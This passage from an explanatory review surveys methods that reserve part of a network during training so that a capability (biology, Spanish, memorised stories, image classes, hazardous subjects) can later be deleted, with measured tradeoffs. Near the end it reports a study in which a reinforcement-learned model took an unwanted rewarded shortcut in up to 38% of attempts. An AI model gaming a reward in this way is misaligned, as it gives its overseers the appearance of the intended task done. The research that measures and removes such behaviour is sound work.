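For a labelled target text, the program calculates the gradient for every weight as usual, then replaces it with zero outside the reserved part:

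$$\nabla_\theta L=\big(\nabla_{\theta_{\mathrm{reserved}}}L,\ \nabla_{\theta_{\mathrm{rest}}}L\big)\ \longrightarrow\ \big(\nabla_{\theta_{\mathrm{reserved}}}L,\ 0\big)$$

The rule in the middle row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer removes the target by setting all the reserved weights to zero.

An unlabelled biology article can change any weight, as the last row shows, but in practice the reserved part takes up most of what the model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, routing the labelled text builds useful features in the reserved part. Those features also respond to related unlabelled text and reduce the model's error on it, so little error remains to drive the same learning elsewhere. In one experiment, they confined what a 303-million-parameter model learned from the single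 token "California" to one dimension of its activations. That dimension also became closely aligned with the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had never routed.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. When they fed it Spanish text without masking, the reserved weights received much larger updates, relative to their size, than the other weights did. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size cannot be the whole explanation.

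### What the reserved part costs, and how well it comes out

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM by removing biology from models trained on English Wikipedia, a setup that Wybitul and colleagues later reused. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A high figure in the first column means thorough removal, and a low figure in the other two means little damage.

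| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models beat the ordinary model on general knowledge because they spent the same computation on less biology and more of everything else. SGTM gave up about 5% of the computation and harmed neighbouring subjects more than the weak filter did. But it removed more biology than either filter, since its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on the other subjects. The same held when the researchers targeted military history and warfare.

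SGTM's removal was also harder to reverse than RMU's. The model unlearned with RMU matched the ordinary model at biology again after 13 million tokens of further training on the subject. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 92 million. The SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which might have slowed its relearning, so the researchers also retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. In that comparison, the SGTM model took about as long as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, so SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

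Before the deletion, the SGTM model was already poor at biology, matching an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Only its small reserved part could learn from the labelled articles, so the removal looks clean partly because the model had never learned the subject well. A looser version, with four times as many reserved neurons and some weights trained on all the data, cut that deficit to 30%. But it also kept more biology after the deletion, when its biology figure was 88% instead of 99%.

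### A target that was most of the data

Most trials of these methods use small targets, such as biology, at about 3.7% of the tokens. The experiment with English and Spanish is an exception. Shilov and colleagues trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories and their Spanish translations. Spanish made up 718 million of about 1.2 billion tokens, or roughly 60%, because the tokenizer splits Spanish words into more pieces. The reserved part of the largest model was again one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons.

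With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model's loss on Spanish after deletion was almost as high as that of a model that had never seen Spanish. Its English was a little worse than that of a model trained on data with 99% of the Spanish filtered out, and about as good as that model's English 80% of the way through training.

The researchers also left more of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much leaked into the rest of the network. They defined leakage as

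$$\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of 0.7%. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, but it was higher in smaller models.

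This is good evidence that a target can dominate the training data and still be removed almost completely, as Korean was in the UNDO experiments. But a target can be frequent without other skills depending on it. English does not depend on Spanish, and the Spanish stories contained no information that was missing from the English versions. The small reserved part may also have learned Spanish poorly, as it did biology. The researchers did not vary the share of Spanish, so the experiment does not show whether frequency affects removal.

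### Separate neurons for repeated text

Verbatim repetition is the purest case of heavy training, because each extra copy adds training but no new content. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each, so the repeated stories made up nearly two-fifths of its training data. For comparison, they trained another model whose repeated material included strings of random tokens. They then used two existing methods to find and delete the neurons responsible for the memorised text.

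Deleting the parts of the model that stored memorised text damaged the model more when that text was natural stories than when it included random strings. Both were repeated equally often, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference. The natural stories resemble the rest of the data, so the model could memorise them with features it already used for ordinary language. Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, gradient descent does not settle on the solution that keeps memorisation in separate features, because it favours solutions with small weights.

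The first method tried was plain gradient masking, which sent updates from repeated stories to one set of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and updates from all other text to another. The model became worse at new stories, since most of its neurons could learn nothing from the repeated ones. Deleting the memorisation neurons also did more harm the longer training went on, because they had been active in every forward pass and the other neurons had adapted to them. SGTM probably avoids this adaptation by switching off its reserved part for some of the training text.

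Memorisation sinks solve the problem without blocking any gradients. In each MLP, 70% of the neurons are always active, and the other 30% form a pool. Each story has an identifier that activates the same three-tenths of the pool whenever the story appears. All the active neurons learn from the story, but the shared ones are also updated by every other story. Those updates partly overwrite what the shared neurons have memorised, much as Eichin and colleagues found for repeated texts in ordinary models. The story's own neurons are overwritten less, so the memory builds up there. Once they can predict the story, little error remains, so the story causes only small updates to the shared neurons.

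After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With sinks, deletion raised it to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeats, so it had kept what it learned from the repeats about language in general. In larger models (360 million and 1.7 billion parameters) trained mostly on web text, deletion closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method therefore separated much of the memorised text from general ability, but far from all of it. It still worked when up to 10% of the repeats had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50%.

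In a follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) applied the idea to facts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each of about 6 million articles its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, alongside 500 shared ones. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article, except those that a model retrained without it could also infer. Facts that appeared in several articles stayed. Both results closely matched retraining without the article. In contrast, NPO and gradient ascent damaged related facts about as fast as the targeted ones.

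This suits a publisher who wants one article's influence gone, but it makes a widely repeated fact harder to remove. A story repeated 128 times has one identifier, so its memory can collect in one place, while a fact stated in a thousand articles has a thousand identifiers, and the shared neurons learn it because so many articles reinforce it. Heavy training can therefore make removal easier or harder, depending on whether the repeats share an identifier. To make such a fact removable, the developer would have to give the same identifier to all the text that states it before training. Ghosal and colleagues did something like this with the *Harry Potter* books, and the removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

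Switching neurons off also leaves the facts in the weights, and anyone who has the model and the identifier can switch the neurons on again. Setting the neurons to zero would prevent that, and the other articles would each lose only 1.25 of their 100 neurons on average.

### Large targets in image generators

The largest removal targets so far are in image generators. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They treated 131 classes of dogs and their relatives as permitted and the other 869 as restricted. Each attention layer has three branches, for permitted objects, restricted objects and what the two have in common. A language model splits every prompt among the branches. For "a dark assault rifle resting on sand", the restricted branch receives "an assault rifle" and the shared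 branch receives "a dark object resting on sand". After training, the developer detaches the restricted branch.

The researchers combined the score $x$ on permitted classes and the score $y$ on restricted classes into a balanced score, $2x(1-y)/(x+1-y)$, which is high only if the model does well on permitted classes and badly on restricted ones. Accuracy measures whether a picture shows the right object, precision measures whether it looks real, and recall measures how much of the variety of real photographs the model covers. UCE was the best overall of the four unlearning methods they tested.

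| Model | Accuracy: permitted / restricted | Balanced accuracy / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.31 |
| Trained on permitted classes only | 0.80 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.53 / 0.70 |
| UCE, applied after training | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.85 / 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Pristine | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.56 / 0.72 |

Pristine clearly beat UCE, but by these measures it was only slightly better than filtering out the restricted images. Its advantage over filtering was larger in how well the pictures matched the whole prompt. On that measure, Pristine scored 0.63, the filtered model 0.48, the model trained on everything 0.68 and UCE 0.31. Pristine could also draw dogs in materials such as bronze, which were common in the restricted images and rare in the permitted ones.

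The program splits the prompt at the time of use as well, so the splitting might account for some of the drop in restricted accuracy. It cannot account for all of the drop on ImageNet, because two variants that used separate weights without splitting the prompt also cut restricted accuracy to 0.01.

Separation was less complete on CC12M, a larger and more varied collection in which about 38% of the images contained something from 11 restricted categories. The model trained on all the images drew a restricted concept 56.42% of the time when directly asked for it, compared with 13.29% for Pristine and 5.87% for a model trained only on permitted images. On a test of following other prompts, the three models scored 84.21, 82.31 and 79.30 respectively. Pristine therefore recovered more than half of the quality that filtering lost, but drew restricted concepts more than twice as often as the filtered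 model. Labelling errors and a simpler design, without a separate branch for permitted objects, could explain some of this leakage.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues also tried adding the branches after ordinary training and then retraining on all the original data. This separated concepts less well than having the branches from the start. With their newer architecture, balanced accuracy was 0.93 instead of 0.95, balanced precision was 0.40 instead of 0.57, and balanced recall was 0.55 instead of 0.68. The method therefore suits only concepts that a developer knows about in advance.

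### Larger models and rewarded behaviour

Developers of leading models increasingly filter their pretraining data, as Shilov and colleagues note, but trials that reserve part of the network for a capability have used much smaller models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in language-model pretraining, with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to every MLP for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in the main experiment on these subjects it also updated the rest of the network about half the time. The developer can then choose which modules to leave on, so one training run can replace several models trained on differently filtered data.

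GRAM closely matched filtering at almost every model size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects, while the gap on other text stayed small. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects. These results are encouraging, but the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once.

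GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. An ordinary model would match GRAM on the removed subjects after 60% of its training, and would match the filtered model after 85%. However, the data on all four subjects together was only 1% as large as the rest of the data. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on GRAM, describes the results as preliminary. It has not used the method in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

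Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation would survive later stages such as reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related question by routing during reinforcement learning itself, with a reward that also favoured an unwanted shortcut. An 8-billion-parameter model took the shortcut in up to 38% of its attempts. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its improvement on the intended task. Rewarding a behaviour directly therefore does not necessarily make it inseparable from the skills rewarded alongside it, at least when those skills do not need the behaviour.

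### Targets that other skills use

It is much less clear how much routing could help when other skills need the capability being removed. Cloud and colleagues concede that removing such a capability may necessarily harm the abilities connected to it, and claim only that routing could improve the tradeoff. Roland and colleagues likewise warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the target overlaps heavily with what the developer wants to keep.

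SGTM's design suggests that if a developer reserved part of the network for hacking, deleting that part would do little harm to programming. Ordinary programming text would still train the rest of the network, with the reserved part switched off for some of that text, so the rest would learn everything that hacking and programming have in common. But the model could use that shared knowledge to reconstruct much of what it had lost, as Kimi K3.1 Pro may have done. Reserving a part for all of programming would avoid this, but deleting it would remove programming too.

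None of these trials tested the removal of a capability that the model's other abilities depended on. Lisp comes closest, but the training data also contained plenty of code in other languages, so the model could learn to program without it. Spanish, the repeated stories and the 869 classes of objects all appeared often in training, but the abilities that the researchers wanted to keep did not depend on them.
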